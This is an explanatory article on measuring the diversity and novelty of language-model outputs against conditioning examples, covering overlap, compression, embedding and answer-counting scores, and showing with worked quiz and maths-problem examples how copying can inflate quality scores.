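# Measuring the diversity and novelty of language-model outputs against reference examples, and how copying inflates quality scores

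## What is being compared with what

People often give a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a few examples and ask for more of the same kind, such as new exam questions, training data for another model, or a letter in the style of earlier ones. The texts that show the model what to produce are its conditioning examples, whether they appear in the prompt or are used for fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of texts). The texts it generates in response are its outputs.

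Evaluators measure diversity and novelty as well as quality, because a hundred excellent exam questions are of little use to a teacher if they are all the same or if the teacher supplied them. Diversity is how much the outputs differ from one another, and novelty is how much an output differs from a stated body of earlier text. Low novelty can be a sign of copying, which means reproducing an earlier text word for word, or nearly so, beyond what two independent texts of the same kind would share. All of these measurements compare texts with other texts, so a score means little unless the reader knows which texts were compared.

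In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to generate a large collection of instructions (short descriptions of tasks) for its own training. They started with a pool of only 175 handwritten instructions. At each step, their program put eight instructions from the pool, six handwritten and two generated earlier, in a prompt from which GPT-3 generated new ones. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score with every instruction already there was below 0.7.

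ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. The usual score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total number of words in both texts. "Which river flows through Paris?" and "Which river flows through Cairo?" have five words each and share four in the same order, so they score 8/10, or 0.8, and the filter would reject whichever came second.

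The process yielded 52,445 instructions. Wang and colleagues also compared each one with the closest of the 175 handwritten seeds to see how much it differed. Quality needed a separate check, since a filter of this kind lets nonsense through if the wording is new. An annotator read 200 of the instructions, each with one worked instance, and judged that 92% described a valid task but that only 54% of the instruction-instance pairs were correct in every part.

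The recipe is still in use. *SeRL* (2025) applies the same 0.7 threshold to the instructions it generates. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that shows seed examples and requests instructions that are similar in style but do not duplicate them. The prompt asks for both similarity and difference, so a single similarity score cannot show whether the model met both requirements.

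### Four things called a reference

A reference is the text an evaluator scores an output against. In the filter above, the references are the conditioning examples and the model's own earlier outputs, and a high score is bad because it means the new instruction repeats an old one.

Wang and colleagues also use ROUGE-L to evaluate GPT-3 after training it on the new instructions. They tested it on 119 unfamiliar language tasks and scored each response against a gold answer, meaning a response that people had already accepted as correct. The average score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, which they report as a large gain in the ability to follow instructions. The formula is the same as in their first use of ROUGE-L, but a high score is now desirable because the reference is a correct answer.

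A third possibility is to compare outputs with held-out human text, which comes from the same source as the conditioning examples but which the system never saw. A close match to this text cannot come from copying the examples, so it is better evidence that the model picked up the general character of the source. *SeenRef* (Jung and An, 2026) scored the same outputs against texts that a model had trained on and against unseen texts by the same author, and got different results.

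Finally, the reference can be the training data, the large body of text the model first learned from. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) used it in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* to test whether a model had composed or memorised its text. Such overlap is not always a fault, since any writer who mentions a book will reproduce its title. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) therefore calibrates its scores against human writing, so that a value near 1 means the model's text is about as close to the training data as human text is.

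These categories can overlap. When a developer fine-tunes a model on an author's letters, the letters are both conditioning examples and training data. Using the whole training corpus as a reference for *quality* also has odd effects. *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) notes that under BLEU, another word-overlap score, a system that repeats one sentence from the corpus scores 100%, while a grammatical sentence with new word combinations is scored lower because of them.

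### Three comparisons

There are three ways to compare texts drawn from a set of outputs and a set of conditioning examples. Comparing outputs with each other measures their diversity, and comparing examples with each other measures the diversity of the examples. Comparing outputs with examples measures how novel the outputs are relative to the examples.

Comparing the reference examples with each other measures neither diversity nor novelty, so evaluators easily leave it out, but it provides the baseline for interpreting the other two comparisons. Texts of the same kind resemble each other for innocent reasons. McCoy and colleagues found 159 Wikipedia articles in one training set about different years of The Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many sentences recurred across them. A model that wrote a 160th article sharing a sentence with one of the others would be doing what the human editors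 did. Overlap between a model's outputs and the examples is therefore suspicious only when it exceeds the overlap among the examples themselves. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) reports all three comparisons.

A human-written set can provide the same baseline when the prompt contains no examples. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, had six models write practice problems from a description of a maths unit and feedback comments on a pupil's essay. They measured how similar the models' texts were to each other, and did the same for human-written problems and comments for the same units and assignments. The models' texts scored 78% higher than the human ones on similarity of wording and 51% higher on similarity of meaning. The human baseline is needed because some similarity among problems on one topic is unavoidable.

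Diversity and novelty are easy to confuse because both depend on differences between texts. McCoy and colleagues distinguish them with two extreme cases. A model that copies a variety of training sentences is diverse but not novel, while a model that generates the same new sentence over and over is novel but not diverse.

### Four sentences and three systems

Suppose a quiz writer gives a model four questions, which serve both as conditioning examples and as references:

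- Which planet is closest to the Sun?
- Which metal is liquid at room temperature?
- Which river flows through Paris?
- Which gas do plants absorb from the air?

Three systems each return four outputs. The copier returns each reference once. The repeater writes "Which bird lays the largest egg?" four times. The writer produces that question and three others: "Which organ pumps blood around the body?", "Which animal sleeps standing up?" and "Which country has the longest coastline?"

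| System | Share of distinct outputs | Share absent from the references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 4/4 | 0/4 |
| Repeater | 1/4 | 4/4 |
| Writer | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The copier and the writer score the same on diversity. The copier's questions are the human-written references themselves, so they are fluent and match the references' style perfectly. The copier will therefore score higher than the writer on any measure that rewards closeness to the references. Only the right-hand column shows that it copied. McCoy and colleagues similarly point out that a model that copies a paragraph produces highly coherent text but has learned only how to copy.

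A copy baseline is a fake system that returns its input or an example unchanged, so that evaluators can see how copying scores on a metric. Researchers who design molecules by computer use one in the *GuacaMol* benchmark (Brown, Fiscato and colleagues, 2018), where it draws molecules at random from the training set. It scores 1.000 for chemical validity, 0.997 for uniqueness (the share of distinct outputs) and 0.998 for matching the training set's chemical properties, but 0.000 for novelty. A neural network that generates molecules scores 0.959, 1.000 and 0.991 on the first three measures and 0.912 for novelty. Without the novelty score, the copy baseline would look slightly better than the neural network on two of the three remaining measures.

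Researchers were counting outputs absent from the references before current language models existed. *Show and Tell* (2014), on an early neural system for captioning photographs, reports that the system's top-ranked caption was in the training set 80% of the time. Among its fifteen highest-ranked captions, about half were new.

The writer's perfect row also needs caution, because four strings of random words would score 4/4 and 4/4 too. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2025) counts distinct outputs only among the usable ones. Its outputs are programming exercises, and a usable exercise is valid, comprehensible and relevant to the requested topic. Out of 50 exercises, the best prompting method produced the equivalent of about 13 distinct ones, or about 12 when only usable exercises were counted. Plain prompting produced about 8 distinct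 usable exercises.

Measured diversity also depends on what counts as "distinct". *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) examines 420 test questions from several models. Removing word-for-word repeats leaves 398, or 95%, while merging questions that pose the same task in different words leaves 346, or 82%. The set also showed little direct overlap with three public benchmarks. This suggests that the questions were mostly new relative to those benchmarks, even though they repeated one another a good deal.

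The quiz has the same weakness. If the copier changed "Paris" to "Cairo" in one question, its novelty would rise from 0/4 to 1/4, even though the question would be nearly identical to the original. Exact matching should therefore be used alongside scores that measure partial similarity.

### Scores for partial resemblance

The simplest unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens (the word-pieces that models process). "Which river flows through Paris" contains four 2-grams: "which river", "river flows", "flows through" and "through Paris". "Which river flows through Cairo" shares the first three.

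BLEU builds on such counts. It computes the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4, then takes the geometric mean of these shares and penalizes outputs that are too short. For the Cairo question, the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, which gives a BLEU of about 0.67, compared with 1 for an exact copy.

The ROUGE-L scores for the quiz show why the example–example comparison is useful. The writer's questions have an average ROUGE-L of 0.28 with their closest references, only slightly above the average of 0.25 between each reference and its closest fellow reference. The 0.28 is therefore little evidence of borrowing, and nearly all of the overlap comes from "which" and "the". The copier's questions average 1.

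However, word overlap misses rewording. "What is the river that runs through Paris?" has a ROUGE-L of only 0.46 with the original and would pass the 0.7 filter as a new question. Embeddings are meant to catch such cases. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Evaluators generally compare two lists by cosine similarity: they multiply the lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the lists' lengths as geometric vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. With toy embeddings of two numbers each, (3, 4) for the Paris question and (4, 3) for its rewording, the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. An unrelated question at (4, −3) would have a cosine of 0 with the original. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries.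 Questions of the same kind tend to have similar embeddings anyway, so evaluators need a baseline to judge whether a cosine is high.

Perplexity requires no reference text, only a language model that assigns a probability to each next word. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an unfinished sentence about the water of Walden Pond that stops after "beautifully", where likely next words include "blue" and "clear" but not "refrigerator". Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words of a text. If a text has two words, with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Evaluators often take low perplexity as a sign of fluency. McCoy and colleagues do so too, but warn that repetitive text can also have low perplexity. Lower perplexity also does not always mean that text is closer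 to human writing. Luo and colleagues found that text from ordinary sampling clustered at low perplexities, while the human text they compared it with spread over a wider range.

Authorship verifiers compare style by scoring how likely it is that the same person wrote two texts. Two forum comments that both skip capital letters and end every sentence with three dots would get a high score even if one was about football and the other about tax. The Korean verifier that Jung and An trained scores a pair by how much more weight it gives to "yes" than to "no" when asked whether the same person wrote both.

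A model judge is a language model that rates or compares texts. In the standard set-up, as *SurveyEval* (2025) describes it, the judge receives definitions of the criteria and a range of scores, for instance "rate the clarity of this question from 1 to 5", and returns a rating. For its overall quality scores, *SurveyEval* also gives the judge a human-written text on the same topic, which makes the rating relative to that text and curbs the judge's tendency to overrate vague or shallow writing. Several judges can also make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues had three of them check whether maths problems were understandable, solvable and relevant, then reviewed by hand all 1,616 cases in which the three disagreed and overturned the majority's verdict in 26.2% of them.

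## Measuring how much the outputs differ from one another

Diversity scores compare outputs only with one another, so they need no reference text. Some measure repeated wording and others measure closeness in meaning, so the same set can score as diverse on one kind and not on the other. Nearly all can be misleading when one system produces longer texts or more texts than another.

### Repeated wording

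Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. Suppose a system returns "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug". Each sentence has five 2-grams, and six of the ten are different ("the cat", "cat sat", "sat on", "on the", "the mat" and "the rug"), so distinct-2 is 6/10, or 0.6. A higher score means more diversity, and 1 means that no 2-gram occurs twice. Some programs join the texts before counting, which adds the 2-gram "mat the" and changes the score to 7/11, or 0.64. Scores from different programs are therefore not comparable.

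Distinct-n falls as texts get longer, even if the writer stays the same, because common words are repeated. For example, 100 words picked at random from a vocabulary of 1,000 will include about 95 different ones, for a distinct-1 of 0.95. If 1,000 words are picked this way, only about 632 will be different, for a distinct-1 of 0.63.

The length-adjusted form divides the number of different words by the number expected if C words were picked at random from a vocabulary of V words, which is V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^C). Both random samples then score about 1. The correction is rough because some real words are much more common than others and the evaluator has to choose V. The moving-average type-token ratio doesn't require choosing V. It computes distinct-1 inside a window of fixed length, slides the window through the text and averages the results.

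Self-BLEU applies BLEU to pairs of outputs, treating one as the reference for the other, and averages over the pairs. A high score means less diversity. The two cat sentences share 5/6 of their words, 4/5 of their 2-grams, 3/4 of their 3-grams and 2/3 of their 4-grams, which gives a self-BLEU of 0.76. Some versions score each output against all the others at once, which makes self-BLEU rise as the set grows, because every extra output adds another chance of a match. The pairwise version is slow on large sets because 500 outputs form 124,750 pairs, and 50,000 form about 1.25 billion.

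Self-repetition detects long stock phrases. For every 4-gram in an output, the evaluator counts how many other outputs contain it, then adds up these counts, adds 1 and takes the logarithm. The set's score is the average over its outputs, and a higher score means more repetition. Two of the three 4-grams in each cat sentence recur in the other, so each sentence scores log 3, or about 1.10. The score tends to rise with the length of the texts and the number of other outputs, because the formula does not adjust the counts for either.

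None of these scores handles rewording well. In *PLDiv*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took 90 mathematics problems with two different correct solutions each. They replaced the steps of one solution with paraphrases of the other until both followed the same reasoning. Distinct-1 nevertheless rose by 0.47%, while distinct-2 fell by 6%. An inverted self-BLEU, on which higher means more diverse, fell by 18% on average, but for only 66 of the 90 problems.

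### Compression

A compression program such as gzip replaces a repeated string with a short pointer to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more. To score diversity, evaluators join all the outputs into one file, compress it and compare its size before and after.

Some papers define the compression ratio as the original size divided by the compressed size, and others do the reverse. For a file that shrinks from 1,000 kilobytes to 400, the first definition gives 2.5 and the second gives 0.4. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) uses the second definition in its prose but the first in its equation. Its results are all above 1, so they follow the equation, and a high value means repetition. The same check works for other papers because ordinary text nearly always shrinks when compressed.

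The ratio can also measure repeated grammar. A program replaces every word with its part-of-speech tag, such as "noun" or "past-tense verb", and then compresses the tags. "The cat sat on the mat" and "A dog lay under a table" share no words, but they produce the same six tags in the same order. A set of such sentences would look varied on distinct-n but very repetitive on this ratio.

Compression is fast, but gzip finds repeats only within the preceding 32 kilobytes of text. In a large collection, it misses identical outputs that are far apart in the file, so shuffling the outputs can change the compression ratio. Like distinct-n, the ratio depends on length.

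### The effect of length

Shaib and colleagues compared these scores on summaries that six models wrote of news articles, 500 from each of two datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. They also scored three human-written texts for each article: the full article, its first three sentences and the reference summary. They then cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article and repeated the comparison. On CNN/DailyMail, the compression ratios (higher is more repetitive) were as follows.

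| Source | Average words | Words, full texts | Words, equal lengths | Grammar tags, equal lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 452 | 2.615 | 2.268 | 5.250 |
| First three sentences | 76 | 2.369 | 2.274 | 5.250 |
| Reference summary | 52 | 2.277 | 2.189 | 5.179 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.724 | 2.393 | 5.537 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.499 | 2.320 | 5.415 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.543 | 2.960 | 5.627 |
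| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.452 | 2.288 | 5.460 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.453 | 2.288 | 5.389 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.361 | 2.287 | 5.376 |

On the full texts, the journalists' articles appear more repetitive than the summaries of five of the six models, but only because the articles are long. At equal lengths, all six models are more repetitive than all three human sources. By the ratio on words, GPT-4 is only slightly more repetitive than the humans, and on XSUM, GPT-4 and StableBeluga are slightly less repetitive than the reference summaries. By the ratio on grammar tags, every model is more repetitive than every human source on both datasets.

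Truncation discards any repetition that occurs late in the longer texts and gives more weight to openings. The added weight may explain why Llama-2's ratio rose when its summaries were cut, since stock opening phrases would have this effect. The evaluator must also cut and score everything again whenever a new system produces shorter outputs. Even so, leaving length uncontrolled can reverse a ranking. Of two collections of instructions for training models, Dolly looked less repetitive than Open Assistant (2.578 against 2.886) before the researchers equalised length, but more repetitive afterwards (2.832 against 2.370).

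Shaib and colleagues also checked which scores duplicate each other. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most n-gram scores, so reporting several of these scores adds little. It correlated only moderately with self-repetition and weakly with self-BLEU. Length correlated highly with all scores based on the proportion of distinct words or n-grams, moderately with pairwise scores, and hardly at all with self-BLEU. BERTScore, a pairwise score that compares words through embeddings, barely varied between sources once lengths were equal.

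They therefore advise reporting the compression ratio on words and on grammar tags, self-repetition and self-BLEU, always with the average length of the texts. This is a sensible way to avoid redundant scores, but the study collected no human judgements of diversity, so the correlations between scores cannot show which scores match what readers notice.

### The number of outputs

The number of outputs also has to be equal across systems. If a model picks one of ten equally likely ideas each time it answers, five answers will contain about 4.1 different ideas on average, or 82% of the number of answers. Fifty answers from the same model will contain about 9.9, or 20%. An evaluator who compares 50 outputs from one system with 5 from another could therefore make either look more diverse by choosing whether to report the count of different ideas or their share of the answers.

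Randomly discarding outputs until the sets are the same size solves this, though a single random sample may be unrepresentative. In their study of maths problems and essay feedback, Tan and colleagues drew 20 random samples of each model's outputs, each the same size as the human-written set for the same unit or assignment, and averaged the scores.

They also masked details that can raise diversity scores without making the material more varied. A model can write the same maths problem many times with new names and numbers, so they replaced names, variables and numbers with labels such as "[whole number]". In the essay feedback, they replaced quotations from the pupil's essay. The models' comments were 27–50% more similar in meaning than the teachers' comments before masking and 48–59% more similar after it, because quotations had accounted for more of the variety in the models' comments.

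### Differences in meaning

Mean pairwise distance is the usual score based on embeddings. The evaluator computes 1 minus the cosine similarity for every pair of outputs and takes the average. A set of identical texts scores 0, and a higher score means the outputs are more diverse.

Very different sets of outputs can have the same average pairwise distance. If ten outputs consist of two unrelated texts, each repeated five times, 25 of the 45 pairs have a distance of 1 and 20 have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.56. Ten different texts, each at a distance of 0.56 from all the others, get the same score.

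The Vendi score separates these cases by estimating the effective number of unrelated texts in the set. It uses a square table of the cosine similarities between all n outputs, with every entry divided by n. The table's eigenvalues measure how much of the set's content lies along each independent direction. They add up to 1 and can be treated as shares. The score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy, exp(−Σ λ ln λ), where each λ is an eigenvalue. Entropy is 0 when one share is 1 and highest when all shares are equal, so the Vendi score is 1 for identical texts and n for n unrelated ones. The two groups of copies above score 2, while the ten different texts score 6.

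The quiz question about Paris and its rewording have a cosine of 0.96, which gives eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.02 and a Vendi score of 1.10, so they count as barely more than one question. Scores can only be compared between sets of equal size, because the maximum is n.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures of this kind on sets of 10,000 items. The sets varied in one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, or how far apart the topics were. A measure that ranks the sets in the right order has a correlation of 1. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score averaged 0.77 over the three properties. Graph entropy, which computes the entropy of each text's distances to the other texts and adds up the results, did best with 0.88.

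Mean pairwise distance did well on artificial data but lost about half of its correlation on the Wikipedia sentences, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. However, its results depended on the embedding model, and with one alternative model it performed reasonably when the researchers varied the number of topics or their balance.

Graph entropy values are hard to interpret, which is a drawback in practice. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan et al., 2026) scored 1,000 lines of news and then 1,000 lines from a mix of news and scientific abstracts. The Vendi score rose from 90 to 138, while graph entropy dropped slightly, from 6898.4 to 6897.5. The Vendi score is probably the better choice for a report that people have to interpret, even though it ranked lower in the benchmark.

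The embedding model matters at least as much as the formula, because it determines which differences count. The *emb-diversity* study also compared about 800 human essays with about 800 model-written essays on the same topics. With embeddings of meaning, the mean pairwise distance was 0.825 for the human essays and 0.824 for the models' essays. With learned style embeddings, it was 0.348 for the human essays and 0.089 for the models'. Vendi scores showed a similar pattern, with 89.0 for the human essays and 83.8 for the models' on meaning, and 3.3 and 1.57 on style.

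The models' essays varied about as much in meaning as the human ones but sounded far more alike. The similar variety in meaning may partly reflect the study's design. Both sets answered the same range of essay prompts, and differences between topics would produce a large average distance even if all the essays on any one topic made the same argument. Comparing essays within each prompt would show whether this happened.

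### Counting different answers

When a person asks for a riddle or a holiday destination several times, the number of different answers is more informative than an embedding distance. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as one.

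The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100. To score a model, they sample ten answers to a prompt and sort them into groups one at a time. The classifier compares each answer with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group it matches, or starts a new one if it matches none. The score is the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

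They ran 20 models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,100 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.76 different answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and Llama 3.1 405B gave 3.20. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave 6.74. Eight of the researchers also wrote answers to 100 of the prompts. Their answers were more diverse than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at one institution.

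Training for helpfulness seems to account for much of the narrowing. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same counting method on two versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, gave 8.13 different answers out of ten, while the version trained to follow instructions gave 2.58. However, the base model's answers were much worse, and a plain count gives good and bad answers equal credit.

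The classifier is a weak point because it is wrong one time in five. Its mistakes can accumulate, since the tenth answer counts as new only if it avoids a false match with up to nine groups. The base model's score of 8.13 suggests that false matches are rare when answers really differ, so the errors probably concentrate on borderline pairs.

The count also doesn't reflect how evenly the answers are spread across groups. Ten answers split 8–1–1 and ten split 4–3–3 both form three groups, but a user of the first system will get the same answer about 80% of the time. Semantic entropy accounts for this. It groups answers that imply each other, adds up the answer probabilities within each group to get p, and computes −Σ p ln p over the groups. With shares of the ten answers as probabilities, the 8–1–1 split scores 0.64 and the 4–3–3 split scores 1.09. A higher score means more diverse answers,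 and 0 means that every answer has the same meaning.

In the full version of semantic entropy, p comes from the probabilities the model gave to its answers, so the evaluator needs access to them. Researchers first used semantic entropy to detect when a model was making up facts. A high score is a warning sign when a question has one right answer, and it indicates useful variety only when many answers are acceptable.

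### Agreement with human judges

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) compared several of these scores with human judgments in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*. Three annotators read solutions to 50 practical puzzles and chose which of two models showed the broader range of ideas. The researchers measured each score's agreement with the majority choice on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Semantic entropy reached 0.56 and cosine similarity 0.49, compared with 0.37 for distinct-1, 0.35 for self-BLEU and 0.34 for distinct-2. The test was small, but the scores that measure meaning agreed with the annotators more than those that measure wording, as one would expect when annotators are judging ideas.

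The most widely used test sets come from *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020). In the basic procedure, a paid worker writes five different continuations of a text, which form a high-diversity set. The worker then picks one of the five and rewrites it five times, keeping the content the same, to form a low-diversity set. A diversity score passes the test if it distinguishes the two kinds of set.

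*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) uses these sets to test a score based on conditional surprise. A language model reads the outputs in sequence, and the score measures how unpredictable the last one is given the rest. A second factor lowers the score of incoherent text, since random words would otherwise count as very diverse. On the part of the test where the method did best, its correlation with the high and low labels was 0.729, compared with 0.796 for sentence embeddings. With the best possible cut-off, it sorted 84.6% of the sets correctly, compared with 89.7% for embeddings.

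The comparison may slightly understate how well conditional surprise measures diversity. Khoriaty and colleagues found that workers tended to choose dramatic endings to rewrite, and these are unpredictable in themselves, which raises the scores of the low-diversity sets.

The embedding score that performed best here is an average over pairs, a type of measure that Su, Wegmann and colleagues advise against. The two findings are compatible, because the usefulness of an average depends on the texts being compared. Five paraphrases of one sentence are close together in any reasonable embedding, so a plain average is enough to distinguish them from five different continuations. The average is less informative for thousands of texts on dozens of topics, because sets that vary in different ways can have the same average.

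Tevet and Berant also had people rate the diversity of sets of ten model outputs on a five-point scale. Ba and colleagues used these ratings to test their own score, which is based on the distances along the shortest network of links that connects all the texts. The score performed well on two of the three tasks but poorly on story completion, where 58.1% of the sets contained exact duplicates. People's ratings depended heavily on how many different responses a set contained, but adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the score. Its correlation with the ratings improved when Ba and colleagues removed the duplicates. Duplicates directly affect the Vendi score, which is an advantage if the aim is to match what readers notice.

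These scores have not been checked against human judgments much beyond this scale. According to *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), Tevet and Berant concluded that people find it hard to judge diversity in sets of more than ten sentences. People also tend to confuse diversity with quality. For hundreds of long documents, the evidence for any of these scores comes from artificial tests, such as the Wikipedia benchmark, and from spot checks by hand.

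### How alike current models' answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers are by having each model answer each of 100 open-ended requests from real users 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

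Randomly paired answers to different requests are a poor baseline for judging a score of 0.8, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whatever they say. The random pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which makes 0.8 look extreme. The current version of the paper states that these pairs only indicate the scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a better baseline in answers from 43 of the original models. They picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20–32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety.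 The models do repeat themselves, but a cosine of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of repetition than it first appeared.

We don't yet know how people would score on the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. Tan and colleagues did compare models with human authors in their teaching study, and all six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were less diverse than the human authors on both tasks.

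Newer models show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues had 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI write metaphors on twelve topics, and the average similarity within a model was 0.805. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. A count of ideas also depends heavily on which responses are included. With responses that listed several metaphors, the set was equivalent to 6.2 equally common comparisons, but among responses that gave a single metaphor, it was equivalent to only 1.9.

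The researchers also tried different prompts. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised one embedding-based measure of diversity within each model by 66%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant. Much of the gain in the embedding score may have come from new wording for the same few ideas, but an evaluator with only that score might have concluded that the new prompt had solved the problem.

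### Choosing a score

No single score covers wording, style and ideas, so the choice depends on what kind of repetition would be harmful.

| Purpose | Suitable scores | What to keep equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding stock phrases and sentence patterns | Compression ratio on words and on grammar tags, self-repetition, self-BLEU | Text length, number of outputs |
| Checking the range of topics in a large set | Vendi score or graph entropy, with embeddings of meaning | Number of outputs, embedding model |
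| Checking variety of style | Vendi score with style embeddings | Number of outputs, mix of topics |
| Counting different answers to one request | Number of meaning classes, with semantic entropy or the share of the commonest answer | Number of samples, prompt, sampling settings |

For exam questions or training data, it makes sense to score wording and meaning separately, because a set can be varied in one but repetitive in the other. A human-written set of the same size on the same topics shows how much repetition is normal.

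None of these scores can detect copying from the conditioning examples, because the calculation does not use the examples. This is why the copier in the quiz example scored as well on diversity as the writer. Copying can even raise a model's score when its own questions are more alike than the examples are, as the maths problems in the teaching study were. Replacing some of those questions with word-for-word copies of different examples will usually make the set more diverse.

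## Measuring how far the outputs are from the examples the model was given

To detect copying, the evaluator has to compare the outputs with the examples the model was given. One sound way is to score every output against every example, keep the highest similarity score for each output, and report the distribution of those scores. The median, 95th percentile and maximum are enough for most purposes. The evaluator should also read the highest-scoring pairs, because the scores don't distinguish a shared stock phrase from a shared passage that is the point of the text.

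Averaging an output's similarity over all the examples would hide copying. Suppose a model receives 15 examples and returns one of them word for word. If the copy has a similarity of 1 with its source and 0.1 with each of the other 14, its average similarity is 0.16. An original text with a similarity of 0.2 to every example has a higher average, 0.2. The closest-match score is 1 for the copy and 0.2 for the original text. Averaging closest-match scores over many outputs also hides copying. If 95 outputs score 0.3 and five are exact copies, the mean is only 0.335.

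The baseline is the similarity of each example to the closest other example. Closest-match scores tend to rise with the number of texts available to match, and with 15 examples, each output has 15 texts to match while each example has only 14. The evaluator can correct for this by leaving out one example at random when scoring each output.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-R²*, made this kind of comparison to rule out overlap between their training tasks and a test. They trained a model on about 4,000 generated office tasks, then tested it on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. For each GDPval prompt, they found the generated task with the most similar embedding. The cosine similarity averaged 0.43, compared with 0.46 between a GDPval prompt and the most similar other GDPval prompt, and 0.93 between a prompt and its paraphrase. On average, the generated tasks were therefore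 no closer to the benchmark's prompts than those prompts were to each other. However, five near-copies among the 220 prompts would have raised the average by only about 0.01, so the maximum similarity would have been more informative.

This check looked for the output closest to each reference example. Looking instead for the example closest to each output measures the share of outputs that are copies. If half of 1,000 outputs repeat the same one of 15 examples, the search from the outputs gives 50%, while the search from the examples shows that the model copied one example in 15. Both figures are worth reporting.

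### What each measure catches and misses

Suppose the model was given this maths problem as an example: "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 to Anna. How many apples are left?" The table compares it with four possible outputs.

| Output | Longest shared run of words | Share of 2-grams in the example | ROUGE-L | Share of 3-character runs in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-copy: "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 to Anna. How many apples remain?" | 12 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
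| Renamed copy: "Sam has 15 pears and gives 6 to Lucy. How many pears are left?" | 2 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reworded copy: "Anna takes 5 of Tom's 12 apples. How many does he still have?" | 2 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| New problem: "Tom picks 12 apples a day. How many apples does he pick in a week?" | 3 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

All four measures identify the near-copy. The reworded copy keeps the names, the numbers and the subtraction, but it scores lower for similarity than the new problem on three of the four. Any cut-off on those three measures that rejects the reworded copy would also reject the new problem.

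The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words or tokens that two texts share. Long runs are strong evidence of copying, because two people writing independently rarely produce the same twelve words in a row. But a single changed word breaks the run, so the renamed copy shares only two words in a row with its source.

The share of an output's n-grams that also appear in the examples measures how much of the output the model could have assembled from them. If the evaluator pools the n-grams of all the examples, this measure can catch an output stitched together from several of them, which closest-match scores tend to miss. When n is small, it also counts phrases anyone would use, such as "how many".

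ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, so it gives the renamed copy a higher score than the new problem. But it divides by the combined length of both texts, so a copy inside a longer output can get a low score. If a 100-word output contains a whole 20-word example and no other overlap, ROUGE-L is (2 × 20)/(100 + 20), or 0.33. Dividing the 20 shared words by the length of the example instead gives 1.

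Character overlap is useful when a model changes spellings or word endings, since "Tom" and "Tom's" still share most of their letters. But unrelated English texts also share many short runs of letters. The character-overlap scores for the reworded copy and the new problem differ by only 0.03.

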